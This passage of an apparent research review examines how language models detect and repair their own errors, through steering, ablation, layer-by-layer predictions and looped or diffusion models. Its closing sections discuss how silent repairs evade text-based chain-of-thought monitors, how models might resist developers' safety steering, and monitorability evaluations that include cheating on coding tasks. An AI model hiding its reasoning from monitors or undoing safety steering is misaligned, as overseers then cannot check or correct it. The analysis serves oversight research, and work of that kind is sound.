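This formula multiplies the hidden state's component along the error direction by 1 − α, so it doesn't steadily push the model away from errors. When α is 1, the component disappears. When α is 2, a component of +3 becomes −3 and a component of −3 becomes +3, so the same change makes some hidden states look less like errors and others look more like them. At the strongest setting, where α is 8, the component changes sign and becomes seven times as large. Small or mixed effects are therefore unsurprising, whatever role the signal plays.

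The researchers also used the probe to choose among several solutions to the same problem. With 12 solutions from the 3B model, the probe's choice was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. A perfect selector would have reached 88%, the share of problems with at least one correct solution. The probe's small gain over random choice fits its weak performance on different attempts at the same problem. The experiment doesn't test causation, because the researchers didn't change any hidden states.

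The same is true of the attempt to prompt for corrections. Asking the models to revise every solution lowered accuracy by three points, while asking only when the answer was wrong raised it by one. Even with perfect detection, these models could rarely fix their mistakes when asked.

The fourth intervention, activation patching, copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Fully replacing the new attempt's states lowered the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and using an equal blend of the copied and original states lowered it to zero. Yuan and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence that the error signal is not causal. But hidden states also carry information about the surrounding words and numbers, so states from one solution may not fit another. The drop in accuracy shows that this kind of patching disrupts the model, which could happen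 whether or not the error signal is causal.

Subtracting only the error direction gave a more favourable result in the same table, raising the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the 7B figures in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so this is probably a rise from five right answers to seven on 15 questions, too few to support either side.

### Why both results can hold

The two groups of researchers built different directions and tested them on different mistakes:

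| | Phan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the direction separates | Recovered runs from ordinary ones, all with right answers | Wrong solutions from right ones |
| How steering applies it | Adds the same vector every time | Rescales the amount already present |
| Main test | Planted errors in easy steps | Models' own errors on competition problems |
| Best steering result | 77% to nearly 90% | 60% to 64% |

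The error direction of Yuan and colleagues probably largely reflects how hard the problem is, as the comparisons within single problems suggested. Removing that signal doesn't make the problem easier. The critique vector comes from runs in which the model met an error and still answered correctly, so adding it may make the model check or recalculate more often. This helps more with planted errors in easy steps than with a model's own mistakes.

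On this reading, the small gains that Phan and colleagues found on ordinary benchmarks are consistent with the failures that Yuan and colleagues reported. Both results suggest that steering can make a model use an ability it already has but can't give it one it lacks. One group also used reasoning models for these tests, while the other used ordinary ones. Testing both directions on the same model, with both planted and natural errors, would show how much each difference matters.

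Some error signals evidently affect what a model does, at least when someone asks it to check its answer. In the trivia experiment in the previous section, restoring one hidden state brought back most of a model's ability to judge its own answer. "Diagnostic, not causal" is therefore too strong a conclusion to draw from these tests.

### When one component makes up for another

In the other sense of "self-repair", switching off an important part of a network sometimes changes the output very little, because later parts make up for the loss.

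Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this effect on ordinary text. They worked with attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head adds its output to the hidden state, and part of that output directly raises or lowers the score of the correct next token. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and compared two changes:

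self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, later components have made up for the other 0.3.

Self-repair appeared in models from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose after the ablation. It happens partly because a model divides its hidden state by a measure of that state's size before computing the final scores. Removing a head often makes the hidden state smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. By a rough estimate, this offset 30% of a head's direct contribution.

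Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a score and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7, the net gain is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but came to suspect that much of the effect is a by-product of how ablation disturbs the network.

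Later work supports this suspicion for at least one task. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, had four models judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal behind the verdict. Instead of just deleting this signal, the researchers set it to a series of levels λ, from 1 (untouched) through 0 (absent) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). They found that a later unit's contribution to the right verdict roughly follows a straight line:

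contribution = own + γλ

If own is 0 and γ is −2, the unit contributes −2 to the verdict in the unmodified model and 0 after the signal is deleted. Someone who compared only these two states would see a gain of 2 and might call it a repair. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The change in scaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect here. The results cover a single task at a single token, so they may not apply to longer text.

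Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe compensation as dormant backups taking over. They studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Much of this ability comes from three attention heads, yet removing them lowers the model's preference for the right name, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Also removing eight known backup heads lowers the preference 1.9 times as much as expected from the separate effects of all these heads.

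To find such backups, the researchers removed the main three heads and ranked the others by how much their importance increased. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads on the same kind of sentence, seven followed their straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. Some apparent backups may therefore be heads that have stopped opposing the answer, though others could still be real.

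Neither kind of compensation is error correction, because the model hasn't made a mistake. Compensation also tends to preserve the model's usual output, even when that output is wrong. If the intact model would have written 3 + 4 = 6, compensation for a missing head would help it write 6 again.

Ablation results are harder to interpret when other components can compensate for the ones removed. When McKenzie and colleagues switched off their 26 features, restarts fell by a quarter, but other features may have made up part of the loss. If so, the 26 normally account for more than a quarter of restarts. A component may also be important even if removing it changes nothing, because another can replace it.

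Anyone who uses ablation to find the source of silent repairs therefore has to search again after removing the first candidate components, looking for others that became important only after the removal. They also have to check that the model can still do ordinary sums, because it may fail to correct the planted 6 just because it can no longer add 3 and 4.

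## Intermediate predictions: answers that change before they are written

Speech researchers measure how long a speaker takes to stop after an error and then to start the correction. Clock time is little use for a standard language model, which runs the same number of layers for every token. A counterpart of editing latency therefore has to count tokens, layers or hidden reasoning steps instead.

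Tokens are the easiest to count. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote that its working implied half a flat, one could count the tokens from the altered number to that remark, and from the remark to the corrected number. These counts would correspond to the error-to-cutoff and cutoff-to-repair times. An unacknowledged repair has no cutoff, so only the total distance from error to correction can be counted. As with a late cutoff in speech, a long distance doesn't show that the model detected the error late.

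A model can also use the tokens between a problem and its answer for calculation, even if they have nothing to do with the problem. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT)* describes a test in which models had to answer maths problems without writing out their reasoning, sometimes after filler such as the numbers from 1 to 300. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 53% to 32% on generated arithmetic. The scores don't show whether the filler helped Opus replace a wrong answer or just finish working out its first one. To find out, researchers would have to read provisional answers from the model's hidden states as it processes the filler.

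### The logit lens

The usual tool for such readings is the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) presents it as asking what the model would choose if it had to commit at a given layer. Normally a model converts only the last layer's hidden state into scores for the words in its vocabulary. The lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer ℓ:

scores at layer ℓ = W · norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the hidden state, norm rescales it, and W holds a list of weights for each word. A further step turns the scores into probabilities.

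Suppose a model has 12 layers, two numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of two words. This invented example leaves out the rescaling. The prompt is a question about the capital of Illinois. The weights are (2, 1) for "Chicago" and (1, 3) for "Springfield".

| Layer | Hidden state | Chicago's score | Springfield's score | Probability of Springfield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 27% |
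| 8 | (1, 0.4) | 2.4 | 2.2 | 45% |
| 12 | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 4.0 | 73% |

Chicago has the highest score at layers 4 and 8, but Springfield has the highest at layer 12. Chicago's score rises throughout, but the later layers add more to Springfield's. No step in the calculation marks Chicago as an error, although the change looks like a correction.

Real models show the same kind of switch. *Darkness Visible* (2026) examines a 12-layer model in which "moon" overtakes "planet" at the eleventh layer. In a case about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

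The lens itself causes some switches. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that middle layers may store information in a format that the last layer's weights don't fit. A variant called the tuned lens corrects for this by learning a separate adjustment for each layer. At the eighth layer of the same 12-layer model, the plain lens gave the actual next word 17.0% of the time and the tuned lens 24.6%. But because the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, it may find the answer at a layer where the model has not yet settled on it.

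### Why most changes are not repairs

Early layers mostly predict common tokens, which later layers usually replace. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models reading Wikipedia. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Across the four models, later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the early top predictions.

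In speech, a repair requires evidence that the wrong word was ahead at some point. That standard is too weak for a model's layers, because a wrong word is nearly always ahead at first. If every replacement counted as a repair, models would repair most of the words they write.

A late change can also mean that the model needed that many layers to calculate the answer. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in a model whose last layer is 44, the correct result of a large addition emerged around layers 35 to 40, and the numbers predicted before that were unrelated to it. The results of small additions appeared as early as layer 26.

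A convincing case of repair would need a specific, plausible wrong answer that held a clear lead over several layers, under both lenses, after the model had the information it needed to choose correctly. Researchers would also need to intervene by blocking the later change. If the model then wrote the wrong answer, they would know that this answer had been headed for the output. The lenses can't show this by themselves, because they only read the hidden states.

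### Capitals and larger cities

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, come closer by looking for one particular wrong answer. They tested 18 language models on questions that included 42 capitals with a larger city to compete with them, such as Springfield and Chicago. Another 20 had no such competitor, as with Paris and Marseille. At each layer they computed

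Δ = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

If m is the lowest value of Δ at any layer, and m is below zero, then

change of mind = min(0, Δ at the last layer) − m

In the invented example, Δ is −1 at layer 4 and +1 at layer 12, so the change of mind is 1. The time to decision is the layer from which the right answer stays ahead, here layer 12. The name "change of mind" is slightly misleading, because the answer needn't change. If Δ had ended at −0.5, the model would have answered Chicago but still had a change-of-mind score of 0.5.

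Both measures were generally higher when there was a competitor, although the change-of-mind measure did not follow this pattern for gender stereotypes or logical arguments. OLMo-2 13B favoured the larger city in its middle layers and the capital in later layers. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B favoured the capital throughout, while GPT-2 kept favouring the larger city.

Word frequency could explain part of this. "Chicago" is probably a more common word than "Springfield", and early layers give common words higher probability. In the pair without a competitor, the capital is also the more famous city. A fairer test would use two names that are equally common.

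The researchers also had 56 people type the 42 capitals and recorded every keystroke, including backspaces. In many comparisons, though not all, adding the layer measures to the model's final scores improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times and typing. This is the most direct link so far between layers and human processing time. It shows that models and people have trouble with some of the same questions, but people can answer slowly without correcting themselves.

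### Tokens that settle late

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, measured how late in a reasoning model's layers its predictions settle. They compared each layer's probabilities with the last layer's, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if this distance first falls to 0.5 or less in roughly the last 15% of the layers. In their example, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while results after "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" settled earlier once the model had already written it.

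The share of deep-thinking tokens in a response correlated with accuracy at 0.687 on average, across eight model settings and four sets of hard problems. Response length correlated with accuracy at −0.594. Both figures overstate how strong the relationship is for individual responses, because the researchers sorted responses into five groups and correlated the five averages, which hides most of the variation within each group.

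The measure also doesn't isolate repairs, since a token can settle late without any wrong word ever having been likely. It counts only the first approach to the final prediction, so a token could count as early even if the model then switched to a wrong word and back. The stricter rule in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) is the better starting point for finding reversals, because it treats a token as settled only when its top prediction never changes again.

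Chen and colleagues then sampled 48 answers to each problem and took a majority vote among the half with the highest share of deep-thinking tokens. For GPT-OSS-120B on a 2025 maths competition, this vote was 94.7% accurate, against 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and used about half the compute. They don't report a vote among a random half, which might have done nearly as well as the full vote. Choosing answers by length did worse, at around 87%, so the share of late-settling tokens does seem to give some information about which answers are right.

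### Late changes for the worse

Later layers can also push a model away from the right answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' accuracy was about chance (33%), but probes recovered the count from most layers with over 80% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, which nearly always answered "1", the final layer raised the probability of that answer by about 30%.

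These results don't show that the right count was ever the model's provisional answer, since a probe can find information that no layer has turned into a prediction. The lens results also come only from questions the model got wrong, so the wrong number had to be the final prediction. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which the wrong count takes a stable lead 85–93% of the way through the failing models' layers.

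Other errors form early and persist. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) traces 73 wrong answers that a model gave from text captions to questions it answered correctly from the sound. In 46 of them, the wrong concept became dominant in the early layers, and the model never revised it.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) compares the changes that successive layers make to the prediction and flags a layer that sharply reverses the previous change as a source of false statements. The same reversal could be a repair if it moved the prediction towards the right answer, but the size of the change doesn't show whether it did.

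### Conflict inside the network

The conflict account of speech monitoring suggests a different signal, the strong activation of two candidates at once. Hu (2025), in *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, looked for something similar with the Stroop task, where participants name the colour of the ink and ignore the word. "RED" in blue ink creates a conflict. People do better on a conflicting item when the previous item also conflicted, as if the first had put them on guard.

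Hu showed 13 models pairs of coloured words, and 12 of them gave the right second colour a higher probability after a conflict than after a matching item. In one model, Hu found a group of features that were more active in the second item when the first had also been a conflict, and switched them off:

| First item, before a conflicting second item | Errors before | Errors after |
| --- | --- | --- |
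| Matching | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicting | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on matching second items barely changed, so the features matter most when word and ink disagree. But the altered model sometimes repeated "ink", which suggests some general damage. Hu also didn't compare the effect with switching off a similar group of other features. The experiment doesn't test whether these features become more active just before an error, as a conflict monitor's would have to, or whether that activity leads to a repair.

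### Reversals in a model that reasons without text

Some models repeat a block of layers several times before they write a token. Each repetition is a hidden reasoning step, so the number of steps between a wrong answer and its replacement is a more natural measure of editing latency than a layer number. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters and a repeating block of four layers. Huginn was trained with the repetitions stopped at random points, so its output layers can decode the hidden state after any step without the logit lens's approximation.

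Cui and Ye wrote 260 questions with four possible answers each. They gave Huginn each question in 25 answer orders, ran 30 hidden steps and recorded the probability of every option after each step. In one question, they stated that starfish aren't fish and asked what they are. Huginn's probability was first spread over the options, then highest for "fish", and finally highest for "echinoderm".

The researchers counted a reversal when one answer led for at least three steps in a row and a different answer, which was also the final one, later did the same. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and these cases were 34% more accurate than the rest. In 72% of reversals, the dropped answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question. It was the next most similar in 22% and the least similar in 6%.

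The model ended on the right answer in only 52% of reversals. Since the new answer is always the final one, 52% is also the accuracy of the cases with a reversal. If "34% more accurate" is a ratio, the other cases were right about

52 / 1.34 ≈ 39%

of the time. If it means percentage points, they were right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so the ratio is more likely.

Cui and Ye conclude that revising makes the model more accurate. Their comparison can't establish this, because the questions that produced reversals may differ from the others. Comparing the dropped answer with the new one in each reversal would be a better test, but the published shares make that difficult because they add up to 100% over the three wrong options. Either Huginn never dropped a right answer for a wrong one, or the table omits those cases and so can't show how much harm the reversals did.

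Cui and Ye's 25% chance baseline for the 72% figure also looks wrong. With only three wrong options to drop, chance is 33%. The 72% is still well above that, but a model that often starts with superficially similar answers will also often drop them. To show that it drops them selectively, Cui and Ye would need to report how often it starts with the similar option and keeps it. The definition of a reversal also sets no minimum lead, so an option that was barely ahead for three steps during the early, nearly even phase counts as a commitment.

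The researchers varied the difficulty directly. When the wrong options were plausible, the probabilities took 54% more steps to stabilise than when they were obviously unrelated. (The abstract gives this as a 54% reduction for the easy version, but the same figures imply about 35%.) When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps. This is good evidence that the hidden steps respond to the answer choices. The reversals are the clearest record so far of answers that change before a model writes them, but the study doesn't show that Huginn detects its errors.

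### Are other looped models like this?

Huginn's predictions seem to settle later and change more often than those of similar models. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models that repeat their layers. In six of them, the top prediction for 76–89% of the tokens in an answer was already final after the first repetition. In Huginn, this was true of only 33% of tokens, and it took 8 to 11 of the model's 16 repetitions to reach 90%. Huginn's top prediction changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token, far more than in any of the other models.

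More repetitions didn't always help. The researchers also had the models predict the next word of the prompt, where the right word is known. Two models tuned for reasoning, both called Ouro-Thinking, turned more right predictions into wrong ones than the reverse:

| Model | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 6.3% | 3.9% |

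Huginn improved from 45% to 62% on the same test and did not get worse with more steps. The test measures how well a model predicts existing text, so the results may differ for a model's own answers. Harder maths problems led to hardly any extra changes in prediction, except that Huginn changed its prediction more often when sums had more digits.

Models also revise puzzle answers without improving them. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) follows a looped sudoku solver called TRM. Between its 36th and 72nd updates, TRM changed 77 predictions per puzzle and ended with 0.21 more wrong cells. A redesigned model made 24 changes and ended with 1.25 fewer wrong cells. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of repair unless researchers also count how many replaced a right answer.

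Hidden steps haven't replaced written ones either. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence of structured hidden reasoning when Huginn did arithmetic. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), Huginn solved 5.5% of 200 school maths problems without written working, compared with at least 25% with written working in the earlier tests.

### Drafts that a model can revise

Diffusion language models especially need to revise their drafts because they fill several positions at once, each without accounting for what goes in the others. *BackPlay* (2026) explains that each choice can be sensible alone and still clash with its neighbours. For example, a model that assigns similar probabilities to New York and Los Angeles could write "New Angeles".

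Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, use two thresholds. If v is the model's top prediction for a position, then on each pass the system

- fills a blank with v if P(v) > τ_mask
- replaces an existing token with v if v is different and P(v) > τ_edit

A low τ_mask makes drafting faster and leaves more mistakes for later passes to fix. The table gives averages over 33 benchmarks for the 100-billion-parameter version:

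| System | Average score | Tokens per pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaDA2.0, without editing | 72.43 | 3.08 |
| LLaDA2.1, speed mode | 72.34 | 5.93 |
| LLaDA2.1, quality mode | 73.54 | 3.64 |

Editing seems to improve speed more than accuracy. But LLaDA2.1 also had further training, including reinforcement learning, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of editing. In a comparison within LLaDA2.1, letting the model revise earlier blocks of text as well as the current one improved scores but made generation modestly slower.

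The editor learned by restoring randomly altered tokens, but in use it has to correct its own mistakes, which usually read fluently. Yao (2026), in *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, instead trained the smaller LLaDA2.1 on its own wrong drafts. Accuracy generally improved, and the model made fewer edits. It less often miscopied the last digit after reasoning correctly, and less often edited excessively before a short factual answer. Planted errors were also a poor substitute for a model's own in the multiplication and sudoku experiments.

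*Remask, Don't Replace* finds that turning a doubtful token back into a blank gives better results than overwriting it, when both approaches use the same method to find doubtful tokens. One likely reason is that blanking removes the wrong token from the context for the next prediction. Which tokens are blanked also matters. Some systems choose them at random, whereas PRISM, which *NAVIRA* (2026) describes, trains a small extra component to estimate the probability that each token is correct. RemeDi, from *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), learns both to blank its wrong tokens and to rewrite them.

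For all these systems, the number of passes between placing a wrong token and replacing it would directly measure editing latency. A log of the drafts would be enough to count the passes, but it would have to be checked against the right answer because not every edit is a repair.

### Delete and reset tokens

A left-to-right model can also revise its draft if its vocabulary includes tokens for editing. With a delete token, the model writes "3 + 4 = 6", then Delete, then "7", and the system shows only "3 + 4 = 7". Reviser uses a Delete action. A reset token discards the whole answer so far, and the model starts again. The editing latency is the number of tokens between the error and the delete or reset token.

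Much depends on whether the deleted text stays in the model's context. If the system removes both the 6 and the Delete, the model is back in the state that produced the 6, and is just as likely to write it again. Suppose it makes an error with probability p, deletes a share d of its errors and never deletes a right token. With unlimited retries, the chance of a final error is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

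With p = 20% and d = 50%, this is about 11%. But if the model gets a particular step wrong nearly every time, p is close to 1 and deletion hardly helps.

This fits Ye and colleagues' experiments, in which deleting suspect steps and trying again helped far less than training with a "go back" marker, which left the wrong step visible. The models were also trained differently, so the visible mistake may explain only part of the gap.

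A reset would work better than a delete token for drift, because drift has no single wrong word to remove. But a reset has the same weakness as a delete token if the new attempt starts from the same state as the old one.

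## What covert repair means for oversight that reads text

A system with a delete token can log every error it removes. Most people who check a model's work have no such log and can't read its hidden states. They read the text, or have another model read it and flag anything suspicious. If the text doesn't mention a repair, they need another way to detect it.

### What overseers learn from visible corrections

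The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it works as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It lists mistakes first among the things overseers may need to detect.

Visible corrections help overseers estimate how often a model makes mistakes. Suppose two models both answer 95% of questions correctly, but one corrects a mistake in a third of its answers and the other rarely makes one. The first model depends on catching its errors, so it may do worse when they are harder to catch.

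Corrections also show near misses. If an agent about to send a refund writes "wait, that's the wrong customer", it has done no harm, and its developer learns that the agent can confuse two accounts.

A correction can also show where the error was. When Llama 3.3 70B calculated that half a flat was occupied, it went back and corrected the number of flats per floor, so a reader could see which number had been wrong. In the egg problem, the reader has to compare the sums in the trace with those in the answer.

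Repeated restarts late in a long task may be a sign that the model is drifting from its instructions. But if the model returns to its instructions without comment, an overseer has to score each stretch of text against them to find the lapse.

Corrections in a model's text give only an inexact count of its errors. Models often announce checks that change nothing, so counting every "wait" overstates the number of repairs. The count also misses silent repairs, and these two mistakes cancel out only by chance.

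### How many repairs a reader could miss

The planted-error experiments of Phan and colleagues give an idea of the loss. When a model recovered, the right result appeared either by the end of its reasoning trace or only in the final answer. The share of recoveries that a reader of the trace could have seen is therefore at most

recovered in the trace / (recovered in the trace + recovered only in the answer)

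For R1-8B on GSM8K this is 6 / (6 + 55), or about 10%.

| Model and problems | Recovered in the trace | Recovered only in the answer | Visible share, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-8B, GSM8K | under 6% | 55% | 10% |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 42.7% | 20.1% | 68% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 81.9% | 10.8% | 88% |

The larger R1 models more often recovered only in the answer, so their visible share on GSM8K was even lower, at about 7%. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, using the appendix's lower figure for silent recoveries would raise the visible share to 93%.

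These are upper limits because a trace that replaced the wrong sum without comment counts as a recovery in the trace. They also rest on the assumption that the final answers did not mention the mistake, which is true of the examples that Phan and colleagues print.

In 1,000 runs like R1-8B's, each with one planted error, a reader would find about 390 wrong answers and at most 60 visible corrections. The other 550 or so runs would look like ordinary successes to anyone who checked the final answer and searched the trace for corrections.

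An overseer can't estimate total repairs by multiplying the visible corrections by a standard factor, because the right factor varies by model. On the same GSM8K problems, it would be at least 10 for R1-8B and about 1.5 for Qwen3-4B. Among the older models that Yee and colleagues tested with large errors, GPT-4 acknowledged up to 83% of its recoveries and Claude 3 Opus at most about 2%.

The shares may also differ for errors that models make themselves. R1-8B recovered silently from only about 11% of its own wrong traces, probably because redoing a hard step helps less than redoing an easy sum.

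The R1 models might also correct more mistakes in traces they wrote entirely themselves, since QwQ checked its reasoning more when the opening was in a familiar style. That would raise the visible share, but these experiments don't include a count of the natural errors that a model fixed before its trace ended. To calculate that share, researchers would have to mark every error in a sample of ordinary traces, including the corrected ones, and record which corrections the model acknowledged.

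### Does a silent repair matter?

One view is that a silent repair is harmless or even desirable. The user wanted to know how much Janet earns, and $18 is correct. An apology for the earlier sum would make the text longer without improving the answer.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, make a related argument about steps that a model leaves out. A model doing long multiplication may not write that 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the incomplete reasoning. They conclude that overseers need enough information to judge what the model did, but don't need a full record of its computation.

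By this standard, the egg problem is close to harmless. The text lacks only a remark that the two sums disagree. The model writes the correct sum in its final answer, and any competent monitor can add three and four.

An uncorrected error is harder to interpret than a missing step because it leaves two incompatible statements in the text. In arithmetic, a reader can work out which is right. But if an agent writes that it has permission to delete a folder and later acts as if it doesn't, the reader may be unable to tell whether it had permission or why it changed course.

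The opposing view is that silent repair weakens the link between the written reasoning and the answer. A monitor that read only the trace in the egg problem would predict an answer of $20. Using the same method on R1-8B's GSM8K answers, it would be wrong for nearly 60% of the traces that a planted error had spoiled. In R1-8B's ordinary runs, however, the trace and the answer differed in correctness only 2.6% of the time, and grading mistakes probably account for some of those cases. On school maths, then, the written conclusion is usually a good guide to the answer.

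A model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* tested this with pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash denied that the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, citing their hemispheres. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it denied that too, arguing that the comparison makes no sense across continents. Each argument supports the answer it was given for, but the two answers can't both be right.

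By the researchers' criteria, such contradictions affected 13.49% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. They show that an answer can follow from the written steps even when something else determined it, although they are not repairs, since the model corrected nothing.

A silent repair is also more worrying when the model did more work without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks on which it only tends to. Silently redoing the sum of three and four takes almost no unwritten work, so it is weak evidence that a model could carry out a long plan in its hidden states. Silently correcting a mistake that takes ten steps to find would be much stronger evidence. Planted-error experiments could measure how much unwritten work a model can do by making the errors progressively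 harder to find.

Actions raise a different problem, because correcting a setting doesn't always undo what happened in the meantime. If an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line and quietly switches it off a day later, the final settings are correct but the customer may still owe roaming charges. The customer needs to know about the mistake even though the agent has corrected the setting.

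A model's ability to recover from steering could also hinder oversight, because the model has no way to distinguish an attacker's steering from a developer's. McKenzie and colleagues point out that resistance to steering might protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its hidden states, but might also undo steering that a developer uses to make the model safer or more honest.

This concern is hypothetical so far. The experiments steered models towards irrelevant subjects such as body positions, and the researchers list safety-related steering as an open question. Successful restarts were also rare. Silent resistance would be worse for a developer than an announced restart, because the text would not show why the steering had failed.

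A silent repair does little harm when a reader can check both versions and the error had no effect before it was corrected. It matters more when the overseer depends on the text to learn what the model was trying to do, or when the model acted on the mistake before correcting it.

### What monitorability evaluations measure

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. Developers therefore test how much a monitor can learn from that reasoning.

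The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. One model does a task, and a second model answers a question about what the first one did. In intervention tests, the researchers make a change, such as adding a hint, and ask the second model whether it influenced the first model's answer. In process tests, they ask which steps the first model took, and in outcome tests, they ask about a property of the result, such as whether the first model cheated on a coding task.

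The main score is

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when the monitor saw only the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less and more often wrote almost nothing. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared longer reasoning of equal length.

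In one of the two exceptions, a test about health questions and a patient's opinion, the researchers' change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and outputs did better than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them.

The card also measures how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the success rates were:

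| Model | Instructions followed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

If a style instruction can change how a model words its reasoning, the model may write "wait" more or less often while repairing just as many errors. Counting written corrections could then give a misleading picture of how often the model repairs its errors.

Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. The card mentions UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, describes the resulting dispute and notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. That paper asked developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards, as OpenAI did here.

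The trend goes beyond one model. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to some changes in architecture and to base models that predict text more accurately. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra reportedly repeats its layers, as Huginn does. If so, Astra might revise some answers in hidden steps before writing anything.

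A model that can do more work without writing it down can probably also fix more mistakes without writing them down. But the results above don't measure this directly, since they concern hints, solution steps and misbehaviour. The intervention tests could easily include a planted error. The monitor would read the reasoning and predict whether the error will affect the final answer. The rate of wrong predictions would show how much silent repair reduces monitorability.

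### Training the repair or only its wording

Developers could reward visible corrections in training to get more of them, or penalise them to get shorter text. Either way, they need to measure separately how often the model acknowledges errors and how often it recovers from them. If only the rate of acknowledgement changes, training has changed how the model writes about its errors.

Rewarding the wording of corrections seems to be the easier mistake. In experiments by McKenzie and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, training taught models to announce corrections without making them correspondingly better at repair.

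Training on corrections can improve repair, as it did for the models trained from scratch with a "go back" marker. How much of the training involves corrections may matter, since lighter retraining on similar data did not help.

Penalising a model for writing corrections might also stop it from fixing errors. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B corrected few of the errors in its own replies until Tsui added "Wait", so a penalty that discouraged the word could prevent many of this model's repairs. The penalty might matter less for the R1 models, which recovered about as often on MATH500 when researchers ended the trace straight after the planted error. A penalty on length carries a similar risk, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it might cause a model to cut important steps from its reasoning.

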